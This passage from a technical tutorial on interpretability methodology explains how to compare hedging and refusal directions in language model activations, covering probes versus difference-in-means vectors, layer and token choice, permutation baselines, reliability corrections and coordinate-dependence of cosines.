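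The discriminant is therefore better for telling hedged answers from plain ones. Along (1, 0), the plain answers score −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the hedged ones score 1, 3, 5 and 7, so the two sets overlap. Along (5, −4), the plain answers score −9, −3, 3 and 9, and the hedged ones score 11, 17, 23 and 29, so a single threshold separates them.

The ranking reverses for writing, where d works better than the discriminant weights. Adding d to the four plain points gives exactly the four hedged points. Adding the discriminant weights, scaled to raise the discriminant score as much as d does, means adding (2.44, −1.95). This covers only 61% of the distance in the first coordinate and lowers the second, as if the question had become less technical. The weights cancel noise when measuring hedging, but that doesn't justify adding them to produce it.

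### Evidence on reading and writing

*The Geometry of Truth* contains the best-known test of this difference. The researchers trained probes on statements about which country a city is in, then shifted the model's activations along the probes' directions while it labeled statements about Spanish vocabulary true or false. They scored each direction from 0, for no effect on the labels, to 1, for making the model label false statements true as confidently as it labels true ones (or the reverse). In the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 for turning false to true and 0.19 for true to false. Difference-in-means scored 0.77 and 0.90, although the two methods classified statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the gap mostly disappeared. Logistic regression scored 0.55 and 0.99, and difference-in-means scored 0.58 and 0.89.

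Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how an accurate probe can have almost no effect when used for steering. They studied regression probes, which predict a number rather than a class. Along each principal component of the activations, the probe's weight is:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the regularisation strength and n the number of examples. Without regularisation, λ is 0. A component that barely varies then gets a huge weight from even a tiny accidental covariance. The probe's direction ends up dominated by components that the model may not use at all.

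The test used Llama-2-7B and the birth years of 8,000 people. It replaced one person's value along a direction with another person's and checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved accordingly. Swapping values along the unregularised probe gave an error of 13.7, the same as with no swap. The best regularised probe reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction trained by gradient descent to make the swap work reduced it to 6.4. That trained direction was 26 degrees from the regularised probe and 85 degrees from the unregularised one.

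Testing the probe on new data doesn't always reveal the problem. It did in Llama, where the unregularised probe's prediction error rose from 0.05 to 0.38. But in a small transformer trained on an artificial task, the unregularised probe predicted unseen examples about ten times better than the regularised one, yet had almost no effect on the output.

The formula also links several of the methods. If the target is a label of 0 or 1, a regression probe with no penalty points along the linear discriminant, and with a very large penalty it points along the difference in means. In the hedging example, a penalty that adds 10 to both variances turns the direction from (5, −4) to (15, −4), and its cosine with d rises from 0.78 to 0.97. Neither end has to be best for steering. In Llama, the probe turned towards the trained direction as the penalty grew, then away from it again once the penalty was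 too large. (Emneby and colleagues tested only one language model, and their theory doesn't cover logistic probes.)

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) found that in Llama-3.1-8B, logistic regression was better for detecting deception and awareness of high stakes, while difference-in-means was better for steering them. For sycophancy, difference-in-means was better for detection and logistic regression for steering, which they attribute partly to the data. The first pairing is the usual one and a decent default, but it needs checking separately for hedging and refusal.

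A direction can also carry information about a label without influencing behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports ablating three directions associated with capitulation, in which a model flips its answer, with probe-quality scores of 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778. All three scored above the shuffled-label baseline, but only ablating the highest-scoring direction changed behaviour, reducing flips by 4.8 percentage points. Three cases are too few to set a probe-quality threshold for predicting which directions affect behaviour.

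A comparison of hedging and refusal should at least use the same method for both. A cosine between a difference-in-means vector for refusal and probe weights for hedging would be hard to interpret, since in the example above the two methods' directions for hedging alone have a cosine of only 0.78. Difference-in-means is the more natural choice if the claim concerns steering, and a regularised probe is a useful second measurement. If the two methods give very different cosines between hedging and refusal, the next step is to look for a nuisance variable that both contrasts share.

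### One concept can have several vectors

Gradient descent makes the problem worse, because many vectors can produce the same output. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 12B codenames for real cities and for numerical functions. They trained a steering vector, added at the codename, to let the model answer questions about the city or function it stood for. They compared the trained vectors with a simple difference, the average activation for the real name ("London") minus the activation for the codename ("City 12345"). The simple difference worked well in early layers, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with it. For the functions, a trained vector was no closer to the simple difference for its own function than to those for other functions.

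The team also repeated the training for one function with five random seeds, and the resulting vectors had low cosines with one another. A low cosine between a trained hedging vector and a trained refusal vector is therefore weak evidence by itself that the two concepts lie on different axes. The researcher needs to train several vectors for each concept and check whether the hedging vectors resemble one another more than they resemble the refusal vectors.

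Difference-in-means has no random seed, but its result depends on the examples. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B from pairs of matching and non-matching answers. For most behaviours, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500. The 150 pairs were among the 500, which inflates the cosine somewhat. Even if the pair differences were pure noise, this overlap would produce a cosine of about 0.55.

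Braun also measured the cosine between each pair difference and the mean difference. For the six behaviours that responded best to steering, the individual differences mostly agreed with the mean. For the six that responded worst, they scattered widely, and some were at right angles to it. Across all 36 behaviours, higher agreement went with larger steering effects and fewer prompts on which steering backfired. This is a quick check to run before comparing hedging with refusal. If the pair differences for hedging point in many different directions, their mean still has a cosine with refusal, but it may not represent any one thing the model does when it hedges.

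Probe weights seem to be less stable than difference-in-means directions. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) splits the topics in a dataset into two halves, estimates a direction from each and compares the two directions. For English text in the smaller of its two models, agreement at the last token was 0.86 for difference-in-means and 0.52 for probe weights. When activations were averaged over tokens, agreement was 0.72 and 0.18. The probes may have been at a disadvantage, because the regularisation was fixed and the researchers did not choose the layers for probe stability.

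If two probes for one concept agree this poorly, near-zero cosines between probes for different concepts aren't surprising. This casts some doubt on the six nearly perpendicular probes in the metacognition study. The paper's explanation is that all the difference-in-means vectors contain a shared signal that the prompt has been modified, while the probes exclude this signal and capture what is specific to each concept. That may well be right, but noisy weights would also push the cosines towards 0, and only comparing each probe with a retrained copy could show how much.

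### Choosing the layer

Each layer adds to the same residual stream, so a researcher can compute the cosine between a refusal direction from layer 11 and a hedging direction from layer 20. If the cosine is high, the same component probably persists between the layers. A low cosine could mean either that the behaviours differ or that the model represents the same thing differently at the two depths. Taking both directions from one layer removes the second possibility.

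Even then, the answer can depend on the layer. *The Geometry of Truth* compares statements such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" with their negations in the 13-billion-parameter model. In early layers, the true and false statements in the two sets separate in opposite directions. Further on, the two directions are at right angles, and in later layers they align. The paper shows this in plots rather than cosines, but it implies that the cosine between the two directions could be near −1, 0 or +1, depending on the layer. The researchers suggest that early layers represent something like how closely the city and country are associated, which goes with truth in plain statements and with falsehood in negated ones. Later layers represent truth more generally. Hedging and refusal might similarly overlap at a layer that represents how sensitive a question is, and point in different directions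 at one that represents how the reply will begin.

Published refusal directions are usually chosen by searching over layers and tokens. *COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) computes candidates at every layer and at each of the last five template tokens, which gives 160 candidates for a 32-layer model. Arditi and colleagues choose among such candidates by looking for typical refusal words in the output, whereas *COSMIC* uses only activations. It adds each candidate on harmless prompts and ablates it on harmful ones. It then selects the candidate that makes activations for the steered harmless prompts most like those for ordinary harmful prompts, and activations for the ablated harmful prompts most like those for ordinary harmless prompts. Since this needs no list of phrases, it could be adapted to hedging, which has more varied wording than refusal.

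Separate searches for hedging and refusal will probably select different layers or tokens. In Llama 3, Zhao and colleagues got the most refusals from the harmfulness direction at layer 9 and from the refusal direction at layer 11. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best layer for steering a behaviour can be well before the best layer for detecting it. To compare the two directions fairly, one can extract both at the best layer for refusal, then both at the best layer for hedging, and plot their cosine at all the other layers too. Choosing the layer with the highest cosine would bias the result.

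### Choosing the token

The choice of token raises the same problem, because a model may represent different things at neighbouring positions. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the template tokens that follow the user's instruction, refusals of harmful requests fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, from 98% to 81% in Qwen2 and from 100% to 85% in Llama 2. Refusal therefore seems to depend partly on those tokens, whose text contains nothing about the request.

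That is a good reason to extract refusal from the end of the template. It also makes the cosine of 0.1 between Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness and refusal directions hard to judge, because the two directions come from different tokens. They argue that 0.1 is low because the activations for refused requests have an average cosine of 0.57 with the refusal direction, against −0.14 for accepted ones. But those figures compare activations with a direction at one position, so they don't show how similar two directions from different positions should be.

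Braun's results suggest that position can have a large effect. He extracted vectors for the same behaviours with seven types of prompt, some of which ended with the answer already filled in. Cosines between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86 across prompt types, although the vectors steered about equally well on average. One likely reason for the low values, he says, is that a model about to produce an answer computes something different from one that has just produced it. The instructions and examples in the prompts also varied, so position can't account for the whole range.

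Averaging over tokens avoids choosing a single position, but it still requires deciding which tokens to include. For their high-stakes probes, Bajwa and Poesio excluded template tokens, which made up 53% of the tokens in a training example and diluted the signal. Excluding template tokens when extracting the refusal direction could remove the tokens where the signal is strongest.

Hedging and refusal may have different natural token positions. A refusal direction usually comes from the template, before the response starts, while a hedging contrast that uses identical questions can only come from the response. A researcher who takes each direction from its own position should also extract both behaviours at both positions, using matched questions for hedging at the end of the prompt, and compare each behaviour's two directions with each other. Suppose the refusal directions from the template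 and the response have a cosine of 0.3. A cosine of 0.25 between the template refusal direction and the response hedging direction would then be nearly as high as the cosine between two directions for the same behaviour.

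## Computing the cosine and judging its size

A researcher who has a hedging direction and a refusal direction from the same layer can compute their cosine in one line of code. Suppose the result is 0.35. To judge its size, the researcher needs to know what cosine to expect between directions for behaviours that have nothing relevant in common, and what cosine to expect between two separate estimates of the direction for the same behaviour.

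### Random directions are too easy to beat

The simplest baseline is isotropic, which means that every direction in the space is equally likely. Take two random unit vectors and rotate the space so that the first lies along the first coordinate axis. Their cosine is then the first entry of the second vector. The squares of that vector's d entries add up to 1, so each averages 1/d, and positive and negative entries are equally likely. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 4,096:

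1/√4,096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

By this standard, 0.35 is 22 standard deviations from zero. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses the same standard and treats any cosine beyond 0.05 as clearly different from chance. Its steering vectors for one model, Qwen-3.5 9B, had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 but did not affect the model's behaviour.

The cosine between two difference vectors easily exceeds the isotropic baseline in size because activations vary much more along some directions than others. A difference between two sets of activations usually has a large component along the high-variance directions, whatever the sets contain. Suppose every difference vector has 20% of its squared length along one such direction, with a random sign, and the rest is spread randomly. Scaled to length 1, each vector has a component of +√0.2 or −√0.2 along that direction,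 so any two have a cosine of about +0.2 or −0.2. This shared direction raises the typical size of the cosine from 0.016 to 0.2, and half the time the cosine is negative, which makes the vectors look opposed.

Real concept vectors show a similar spread. For *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers computed vectors for 500 concepts, such as bread and justice, in Gemma 3 27B. Each vector was the activation at the end of a prompt asking the model to talk about the concept, minus the mean activation for 100 unrelated words. The cosines between pairs averaged 0.032, with a standard deviation of 0.281. Random directions in the model's 5,376 dimensions would have a standard deviation of 0.014. To match 0.281, they would need a space of only about 13 dimensions. (Some of the concepts are related, which explains part of the spread, but most pairs come from different categories.)

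The first principal component of these vectors explains 18.4% of their variance, and its cosine with the model's refusal direction is −0.09. The paper calls the two directions nearly orthogonal. Under the isotropic baseline, however, −0.09 would be highly significant, at more than six standard deviations from zero.

### Baselines built from real activations

A label permutation test keeps the activations and breaks only their connection to the behaviour:

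1. Within each contrast, shuffle which examples count as positive, keeping the sets the same size. If the examples are matched pairs, swap the labels within randomly chosen pairs.
2. Recompute both directions from the shuffled labels and take their cosine.
3. Repeat this B times, with B at least 1,000.
4. Count the shuffled cosines that are at least as large as the real one, ignoring signs unless the researcher predicted the sign in advance.

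p = (1 + count) / (1 + B)

*The Granularity Axis* (2026) uses this formula with 20,000 shuffles to test a direction that runs from small-scale to large-scale social roles. Its results show why step 2 has to recompute the directions. Shuffles that kept the original direction gave strong evidence that the roles' projections followed their scale. The evidence was weaker when each shuffle recomputed the direction, because the original had been fitted to the roles at both ends of the scale.

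Shuffled directions are noise, but they have the same high-variance components as the activations, so their cosines spread much more widely than those of isotropic directions. Adding examples doesn't narrow this baseline, because it shortens the shuffled difference vectors without changing where they tend to point. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) applied one shuffling procedure at every layer of several models. The baseline was wider where fewer directions held most of the variance, with rank correlations of −0.78 to −0.98 between its width and the effective number of dimensions. It widened with depth in most of the models but narrowed in GPT-OSS, so each layer needs its own baseline.

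Another option is to draw random directions with the same covariance as the activations. This tests whether any typical direction would give the result, whereas shuffling the labels tests whether the fitting procedure would give it without the real labels. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes this distinction and uses both methods to judge interventions.

Shuffling coordinates instead of labels gives a poor baseline here. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) shuffles coordinates separately for each experimental condition to test whether the differences between conditions are parallel. Doing this to the hedging and refusal vectors would move the high-variance component they share to different coordinates in each vector, which would shrink the baseline towards the isotropic one.

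A real cosine higher than those from shuffled labels shows only that the labels matter. If the refused requests and the hedged questions both involve more sensitive topics than their controls, shuffling removes the difference in topic along with the difference in behaviour, so the real cosine can beat the baseline even if topic accounts for all of it. Shuffling labels only within each topic keeps the imbalance between topics, as long as each topic has examples with both labels. If the shuffled cosines are still as high as the real one, topic alone is enough to explain the result.

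Directions for unrelated behaviours provide a more demanding baseline. The researcher extracts perhaps 50 of them, such as writing formally or in the past tense, using the same method, layer, token position and number of examples, then ranks hedging among them by cosine with the refusal direction. If hedging's cosine is 0.35 and 10 of the 50 are larger in absolute value, hedging has no special relationship with refusal. Data for this is now cheap. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write about two million stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, at about $0.48 per pair, and released them all. The researcher would need to rewrite the stories as chat replies to match a refusal contrast.

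A matched-format control keeps the form of the responses and changes the behaviour. For refusal, the positive set could be short first-person replies that comply ("I can do that for you"), and the negative set could be longer, impersonal replies that also comply. If the direction from these sets has as high a cosine with the hedging direction as the refusal direction does, the form of refusals could explain the overlap.

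### A comparison of sycophancy and lying

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) uses a permutation baseline to compare directions for sycophancy and lying. The aim is to test whether a model that agrees with a user's wrong answer internally represents the answer as wrong. In the sycophancy prompts, a user answers a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?", and the direction contrasts wrong answers with right ones. In the lying prompts, the model is asked whether a statement is true or false, and the direction contrasts false statements with true ones. Each direction is the difference in mean activations at the last token over 200 pairs of prompts. The two sets of pairs cover different questions. Both prompts in a pair use the same template, so the template's wording cancels when the means are subtracted.

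The table gives the cosine between the two directions at a late layer of six models, along with the 95th percentile of 500 permutations.

| Model | Cosine | 95th percentile | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.15 |

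The permutation test probably reassigns the labels within each contrast and recomputes the directions. The paper doesn't specify what is shuffled, but its general notes on statistics mention label permutations.

All six cosines exceed their baselines, but the baselines are high. For random directions, the 95th percentile would be below 0.05 in all six models. A cosine of 0.45 would exceed the baseline in Qwen3-8B but not in Gemma-2-2B. Gemma-2-2B has a higher cosine than Qwen3-8B but exceeds its baseline by less. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is fragile because its cosine exceeds the baseline by only 0.06 and the paper gives no confidence intervals for the cosines. In a plot by layer, the cosines peak between 50% and 80% of the way through the models, but the plot uses Gemma's baseline for all six models.

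The study also includes something close to an unrelated-behaviour baseline. In every model tested, the direction for agreeing or disagreeing with opinions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, had an absolute cosine below 0.14 with the sycophancy direction. Prompts about agreement are therefore not enough on their own to produce cosines above 0.4.

Pandey treats the cosines as supporting evidence. The main evidence concerns attention heads, which move information between tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the 15 most important heads for sycophancy were also among the top 15 for lying. Replacing the lying contrast with another factual task that required judging correctness left the overlap at 13, while using one without that requirement reduced it to 5. Disabling the shared heads raised the model's sycophancy from 28% to 81% but barely changed its factual accuracy.

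This suggests that the two directions share a signal that an answer is wrong, which is also Pandey's interpretation. Prompts define both contrasts, so the cosines don't show that the behaviours of giving in to a user and telling a lie are on the same axis.

### Correcting for noisy estimates

Noise in the estimates usually pulls a cosine towards zero, so two directions can look less alike than they are. Let a and b be the true difference vectors, and let the estimates be a + e and b + f, where e and f are independent errors. In a high-dimensional space, independent errors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to a and b. They therefore add almost nothing to the dot product, but they do make the vectors longer:

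(a + e) · (b + f) ≈ a · b

‖a + e‖² ≈ ‖a‖² + ‖e‖²

Two independent estimates of a have different errors but the same true part, so their cosine is:

r_a = ‖a‖² / (‖a‖² + ‖e‖²)

This is the split-half reliability of a, which the researcher measures as the cosine between directions from two halves of the examples. The same goes for b. Substituting both reliabilities into the formula for the observed cosine gives:

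observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r_a × r_b)

true cosine ≈ observed cosine / √(r_a × r_b)

If hedging has a reliability of 0.6 and refusal 0.8, the observed 0.35 becomes:

0.35 / √(0.6 × 0.8) = 0.35 / 0.69 ≈ 0.51

This assumes that the 0.35 also comes from half-sized samples. If it comes from all the examples, the reliabilities need adjusting first, because doubling the number of examples halves the squared length of the noise. A half-sample reliability of r becomes 2r / (1 + r), which turns 0.6 into 0.75 and 0.8 into 0.89. The corrected cosine is then 0.43. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the same two formulas to support a negative finding. It measured which questions each model answered less consistently when given irrelevant context, and found near-zero correlations between models. The measurements were reliable enough that noise alone couldn't explain this result.

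Results from Scherbakov and colleagues allow a rough check of how reliability grows with the number of examples. Directions from 8 stories per set agreed with independent estimates at cosines of 0.39 to 0.47. From those values, the general version of the adjustment predicts cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories, which matches the range they report. For 500 stories it predicts about 0.98, a little below the reported 0.994 to 0.995.

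The correction fails if the two estimates share errors, as when hedging and refusal use the same direct answers as their negative set. Shared errors add to the dot product, and dividing by the reliabilities magnifies the mistake. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* gives a clear example, comparing sentiment directions from original sentences with directions from the same sentences translated into English and back. All 15 cosines exceeded √(r_a × r_b), the maximum the formula allows, so every corrected value would be above 1. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) interprets a value above 1 as a sign that an assumption has failed, and reports the uncorrected number alongside every corrected one.

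Using a separate half of the direct answers for each behaviour removes these shared errors. When measuring reliability, the researcher should also keep examples on the same topic in the same half, because otherwise the halves are too similar and the reliability estimate is too high.

Correcting the cosine cannot make up for too little data when reliability is very low. In the sentiment study, reliability at the last token was 0.74 to 0.87 for English but only 0.10 to 0.40 for Yoruba, although classifiers could predict sentiment in both languages. For the smallest model, splitting the Yoruba topics in different ways gave reliabilities from −0.12 to 0.28. Dividing by numbers this unstable could produce almost any corrected cosine, and the correction cannot be used at all when reliability is negative.

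Low reliability might also explain some low cosines between probes. Pandey reports a cosine of about 0.1 between the weights of sycophancy and lying probes, far below the values for difference-in-means. Pandey attributes this to the probes overfitting task-specific features. If both probes had a reliability of 0.2, a true cosine of 0.5 would appear as 0.1.

High reliability shows only that a direction is repeatable. At the layer where one model's Yoruba sentiment direction was most repeatable, its split-half cosine was 0.943. But its cosine with a direction for sentence length was 0.997, so the researchers had found sentence length rather than sentiment.

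### Intervals and the choice of layer

A bootstrap interval shows how much a cosine might change with different examples. The researcher draws a new set of the same size from the existing examples, with replacement, and recomputes both directions and their cosine. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the cosines forms the interval. Matched pairs and examples on the same topic should be resampled together. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recommends reporting such intervals alongside a baseline from shuffled labels or made-up concepts.

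For cosines, this range tends to be too low, because resampling adds more noise to estimates that are already noisy. If the observed cosine is 0.35 and the reliabilities for samples of that size are 0.6 and 0.8, the resampled cosines will centre on about 0.27, and the range may not include 0.35. A jackknife avoids most of this problem. It leaves out one topic at a time, uses the variation in the results to estimate a standard error, and centres the interval on the observed value. The sentiment study uses this method with 15 topics.

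Neither kind of interval accounts for choosing the layer after seeing the results. Suppose that hedging and refusal are unrelated and that the cosine at each of 32 layers varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the layers were independent, the highest of the 32 cosines would average about 0.41. Neighbouring layers share much of the residual stream, so the actual average would be lower, but choosing the highest layer could still produce a cosine of 0.35.

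The permutation test can allow for this if the researcher searches all the layers after each shuffle, keeps the highest cosine, and compares the real maximum with these shuffled maxima. The researcher can also choose the layer using some of the topics and compute the cosine on the others, as the sentiment study did with 10 topics for selection and 15 for evaluation. The simplest option is to fix the layer in advance, as Pandey did for the probe experiments, using the layer 85% of the way through each model.

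### Different from zero, or close to one

The squared cosine gives a better sense of how much two directions overlap than the cosine itself. Any hedging vector splits into a part along the refusal direction and a part perpendicular to it. If the cosine is 0.3, the part along the refusal direction has 30% of the vector's length but only 9% of its squared length. The other 91% is perpendicular to refusal. The share along the refusal direction rises to 25% at a cosine of 0.5 and to about half at 0.71. These percentages describe the geometry of the vectors, so a 9% share doesn't mean that 9% of hedging behaviour comes from refusal.

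A cosine can therefore differ reliably from zero even when most of each vector is orthogonal to the other. To show that two directions overlap at all, the researcher compares the uncorrected cosine with the baselines above. To show that they lie on one axis, the researcher needs a corrected cosine close to +1, or close to −1 for opposite poles. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models classify patients' risk, similarly compares the cosine between the directions for false negatives and false positives with the split-half cosine for each. It does so because even two estimates of the same direction won't reach a cosine of 1 if they are noisy.

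In the hedging example, suppose the 95th percentile of the permutation baseline is 0.30. The observed cosine of 0.35 exceeds it, so there is some overlap. But the corrected cosine is only 0.43 or 0.51, depending on the sample size behind the 0.35, so the directions share 18% or 26% of their squared length. They would overlap partially without lying on the same axis. If 0.35 had fallen below the baseline, the behaviours could still be related, since noise or a wide baseline can hide a real overlap.

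For sycophancy and lying, the uncorrected cosines correspond to 19% of squared length in Llama-3.1-8B and 53% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The paper gives no split-half cosines, so these values can't be corrected exactly. For the true cosine to be 1, the reliabilities would have to average about 0.44 in the Llama model and 0.73 in the Qwen model. Those reliabilities seem too low for 200 pairs, given that English sentiment directions reached 0.74 to 0.87 with about 30 pairs in each half. If all the reliabilities were 0.9, the corrected cosines would be 0.49 and 0.81. The two directions would then overlap substantially in some models and modestly in others, but would not share an axis in any of them.

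## Checking whether the cosine depends on the coordinates

All the cosines so far use the ordinary dot product, which gives every coordinate the same weight. The dot product is one example of an inner product, a rule that defines lengths and angles by turning two vectors into a number. Other inner products weight the coordinates differently and can give a different cosine for the same two vectors.

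### Rescaling one coordinate

Suppose that a refusal direction is r = (3, 1) and a hedging direction is h = (3, −1):

cos(r, h) = (9 − 1) / (√10 × √10) = 0.8

Now divide the first coordinate of every activation by 3. The directions become (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their cosine is 0. If the divisor is 6 instead, they become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1):

cos = (0.25 − 1) / 1.25 = −0.6

The prompts and the model's behaviour are the same in all three cases. The two directions have the same sign on the first coordinate and opposite signs on the second, so the relative scale of the coordinates determines the sign of the cosine.

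In general, if a matrix A turns every activation x into Ax, the new dot product of two directions u and v is:

(Au) · (Av) = uᵀMv, where M = AᵀA

Choosing coordinates therefore amounts to choosing an inner product. A cosine of exactly +1 or −1 stays the same under any invertible A, because collinear vectors stay collinear. Other cosines can change, though those near ±1 are harder to change. To reduce a positive cosine c to 0, A has to stretch some direction at least √((1 + c) / (1 − c)) times as much as another. That minimum is 6.2 for a cosine of 0.95, 3 for 0.8, and 1.4 for 0.35.

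### Why training leaves the inner product open

A language model's last step compares the final activation for a context, λ(x), with a learned vector for each token, γ(y), called its unembedding. The probability of token y is proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out why this doesn't determine the geometry. Replace every γ with Aγ and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed. The two changes cancel:

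(A⁻ᵀλ) · (Aγ) = λᵀA⁻¹Aγ = λ · γ

For example, let A divide the first coordinate by 3. The context vector (1, 2) and the token vector (3, 1) have a dot product of 5. Applying A to the token vector gives (1, 1), and multiplying the context vector's first coordinate by 3 to compensate gives (3, 2), so the dot product is still 5. The model's predictions and training loss stay the same, but the cosines between its token vectors change. The same method works for any layer that only multiplies its input by a matrix W, since WA⁻¹ applied to Ax gives Wx.

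Training might still favour one geometry. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* argues, within a simplified model, that gradient descent tends to align the context and token vectors for a concept and to make unrelated concepts nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product. In LLaMA-2, the token directions for different concepts were nearly perpendicular, while directions from word pairs illustrating the same concept were somewhat aligned. This is a reason to expect ordinary cosines to carry some information, but the paper notes that its conditions can fail in real models.

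### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose choosing the inner product by what it should do. They call two concepts causally separable if either can change without the other, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender. Their poster, *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Geometry of LLMs*, gives the requirement: directions for causally separable concepts should have an inner product of zero. If such concepts also vary independently across tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, one inner product that qualifies is:

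⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the whole vocabulary. Suppose their first and second coordinates are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 3 and 1. The inner product of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is then 9/9 − 1/1 = 0. Rescaling the coordinates also rescales Cov(γ), so the inner product stays at 0.

This formula is for directions between token vectors. Refusal and hedging directions come from activations, which transform the opposite way when the coordinates change, so the matching formula for the final activations is uᵀ Cov(γ) v, without the inverse. In the example, that gives (3, 1) and (3, −1) a cosine of 80/82, or 0.98, while mistakenly using the formula with the inverse would give 0.

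The derivation also covers only the output. Cov(γ) describes how the model turns its final activation into a token, but it gives little information about how layer 13 uses what layer 12 has written, and most refusal directions come from middle layers. Even at the output, using this inner product to test whether hedging and refusal are separate is somewhat circular, because it is designed to make separable concepts perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a response to this line of work, reports that the predicted orthogonality appears practically everywhere, even where it shouldn't. High-dimensional vectors are often nearly perpendicular anyway, so a right angle under this inner product is weak evidence that two concepts are distinct.

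### What normalisation layers rule out

The identifiability argument assumes that each layer reads the residual stream through a matrix alone. In a real transformer, a normalisation step comes first. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the activation by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. That size depends on the Euclidean length, so rescaling the coordinates unevenly can change what the model computes. For example, RMSNorm divides (3, 1) and (1, 3) by the same number because they have the same length. Dividing the first coordinate by 3 turns them into (1, 1) and (0.33, 3), which have different lengths. RMSNorm then divides them by different numbers, which no fixed matrix in the next layer can undo.

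Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, works out which rotations and reflections remain possible. With RMSNorm and its gains left in place, one can only reorder the coordinates and flip their signs, provided the gains distinguish every pair of coordinates. Folding the gains into the next layer's weights allows any rotation. With LayerNorm, an older version that also subtracts the average of the coordinates, one can reorder the coordinates and flip all their signs together. Permitted changes shifted the output scores by at most 0.00013 in seven architectures. Flipping signs independently in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, shifted them by 105.8.

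Every change on Sweeney's list preserves cosines, but the theorem covers only rotations and reflections, so it doesn't rule out uneven stretches. For RMSNorm, a short argument fills most of this gap. If A scales the lengths of different activations by different factors, then after normalisation the next layer's input is off by a factor that varies with the activation, which a matrix can't correct. So if the model has to work for every possible activation, A must scale all lengths equally. That makes it a rotation or reflection combined with uniform scaling, which preserves cosines.

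With LayerNorm, the cosine can still depend on the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that subtracting the average, as LayerNorm does, singles out one direction, (1, 1, …, 1). LayerNorm removes whatever an activation has along this direction. One could therefore rewrite a model's weights to add any amount of it to the hedging and refusal vectors, changing their cosine while leaving the model's outputs exactly the same. Subtracting the average of each vector's own coordinates before comparing the two fixes this. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to rewrite LayerNorm as this subtraction followed by RMSNorm, after which the argument for RMSNorm applies.

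So the reply mostly succeeds for the residual stream of a modern model. Yao and colleagues, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, supply a useful test for other cases: if two sets of weights compute the same function but give different values for some quantity, that quantity belongs to the weights rather than to the function. They also list which quantities survive which changes:

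| Permitted change of coordinates | What survives |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Whether two directions lie on one line; the dimension of a subspace |
| Rotation or reflection, uniform scaling and a shift | The above, plus cosines between directions |
| Rotation or reflection and a shift | The above, plus distances and the size of a steering push |

The answer can depend on where in the model the researcher takes the activations. In the basic design, an attention head takes the dot product of a query and a key without normalising either one first. Stretching the keys along one coordinate and shrinking the queries along it by the same factor leaves that dot product unchanged but can change the cosines between keys, so those cosines are arbitrary. (Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, limits the possible changes, but Yao and colleagues show that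 enough remain to alter the cosines.) The same caution applies just after the gains of an RMSNorm. For example, gains of 1/3 and 1 change the cosine between the directions (3, 1) and (3, −1) from 0.8 to 0.

Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has one particular set of weights, so its cosines are facts about that model even if other weights would have given different ones. But they argue that anyone who draws a more general conclusion has to show that the cosine is stable across training runs.

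### Anisotropy and three ways to correct for it

Even when the architecture fixes the coordinates, the high-variance directions that widen a permutation baseline can also dominate the cosine. Researchers correct for this uneven variance, known as anisotropy, by centring the activations, whitening them or removing their dominant components. Each of these corrections can also remove something that hedging and refusal really share.

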